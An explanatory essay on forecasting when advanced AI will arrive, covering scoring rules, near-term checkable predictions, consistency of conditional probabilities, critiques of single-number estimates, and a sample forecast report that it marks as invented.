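| What happens | Narrow | Wide | "2032", with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2030 | 1.84 | 1.46 | 2 |
| Arrival in 2032 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0 |
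| No arrival by the end of 2034 | 1.84 | 1.32 | 3 |

The narrow forecast scores well if it is right but badly if it is off by two years. The person who named a single year gets a score equal to the error in years, up to the cutoff.

Publishing a running total before the milestone arrives would be misleading. Until then, each year adds the square of a forecast's cumulative probability to its score, so whoever forecasts the latest date is always ahead. At the end of 2029, with no arrival, the wide forecast would have a score of 0.057 and the narrow one almost zero. If AI then arrived in 2030, the wide forecast would end up with the better score.

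To learn anything sooner, a forecaster needs questions that will be answered within the next year or two. Redwood Research made predictions of this kind in its response to Anthropic's prediction for early 2027. It expected that AI systems by then might double the speed of research engineering and would succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. It also expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, but warned that the answer could come later if companies keep their best systems private.

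The best questions are ones that people who expect early arrival would answer differently from people who expect late arrival. For example, Naam and the forecasters he criticizes could both predict the next figures from OpenAI's real research tasks, and the result would favor one side. Several such questions are better than one. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 80% intervals should capture about eight of the answers, and would capture five or fewer only about 3% of the time.

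These questions also let an author state precisely what would change the forecast. The probabilities have to satisfy

P(arrival) = P(marker) × P(arrival | marker) + P(no marker) × P(arrival | no marker)

Suppose an author's forecast of 29% by 2030 would rise to 44% if AI passed some test next year, and the author thinks there is a 40% chance of that. Failure must then lower the forecast to 19%, since 0.4 × 44% + 0.6 × 19% is 29%. People often list events that would shorten their timelines but plan to keep the same timelines if those events don't happen, which is inconsistent.

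### The case against a single number

Sarma and colleagues advise using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of relying on a single date. A planner can then ask what to do if advanced AI comes within three years, within ten or much later. Similarly, when considering plans for 2027, thezvi judges a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails without a fallback when superintelligence takes longer.

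Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They write about extinction risk, but much of their argument also applies to arrival dates. An insurer can base a probability on past cases, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory. Forecasters of AI have neither, so they rely on personal judgment, and stating it as a number makes a guess look like a measurement. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can judge something unprecedented.

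Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI doom at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Other estimates in the article run up to 99.99%, and people don't agree on whether "doom" means extinction.

A common argument for stating a probability is that decisions imply one anyway. If a precaution costs $1 million and would save $10 million if advanced AI arrives by 2030, its expected savings exceed its cost when the chance of arrival by then is above 10%. Someone who declines to buy it is betting that the chance is lower, even if they never write down a number.

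The criticism is partly right, as the same example shows. If reasonable weights give anything from 20% to 40%, the precaution is worth taking under all of them, so the exact figure doesn't matter. But the forecast can't settle whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only above 30%. Reporting only "31%" would hide this, while a table of results under different weights would show it.

*Communicating Uncertainty* describes experts who are reluctant to express uncertainty explicitly because they think it conveys more precision than they have, but an estimate given only in words leaves each reader to guess the probability. For example, Anthropic used phrases such as "we expect", which suggested a probability above 50%, and it was unclear to Redwood Research whether the company meant one that high.

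Arrival dates are also easier to test than extinction risk, because forecasters can check related predictions every year. This only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because these checks can expose careless forecasters but can't show that anyone can make reliable forecasts about 2045.

Scenarios also have a weakness, because readers treat a vivid one as a prediction. Lifland told AXRP that the individual details of *AI 2027* were unlikely, and that he thought the group had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to AIs developing the particular goals they have in the scenario. Attaching a probability to each scenario keeps the advantages of both approaches. The objections are strong against publishing a single year, but much weaker against publishing a table of probabilities with its inputs and the date it was made.

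### A complete report

The following report is invented, including its sources.

This forecast was made on 1 December 2026. The milestone is an AI system on general sale that does the work of typical remote office employees at least as well and as cheaply as they do, as judged by an outside trial in 20 occupations. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The expert panel did not assume this, so its dates may be slightly too late for this forecast.

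| Source and weight | By end of 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model, November 2026 (40%) | 25% | 55% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Expert panel, May 2026 (40%) | 5% | 15% | 35% | 65% | 80% |
| Author's own impression (20%) | 10% | 30% | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 14% | 34% | 57% | 80% | 88% |
| If all three share an error | 2% | 10% | 18% | 50% | 70% |
| Final forecast | 12% | 29% | 49% | 74% | 84% |

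The pool is linear because the model and the panel differ on whether benchmark progress carries over to office work, and probably only one is right. The author's impression gets less weight because it is based on the same charts as the model. The only adjustment allows a 20% chance that all three sources underestimate how long messy, poorly specified work will take to automate. The final forecast is therefore 80% of the pool plus 20% of the row below it. This moves the median from mid-2034 to mid-2036. The 25th percentile is mid-2030 and the 75th is 2055, and there is a 16% chance that advanced AI arrives after 2100 or never.

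| Weights (model, panel, author), same adjustment | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% (as above) | 29% | 49% | 2036 |
| Equal | 29% | 49% | 2036 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 36% | 56% | 2034 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 23% | 42% | 2040 |
| As above, pooled by geometric mean of odds | 27% | 50% | 2035 |

After another week of study, the 2030 figure would probably be between 22% and 36%. In August 2026 the author gave 26% for the same milestone and year, and the figure has risen since then because of new data in the trend model. The author sees a 40% chance that an outside trial will find AI completing half of week-long office projects without help by the end of 2027. If that happens, the 2030 figure will rise to about 44%. Otherwise it will fall to about 19%.
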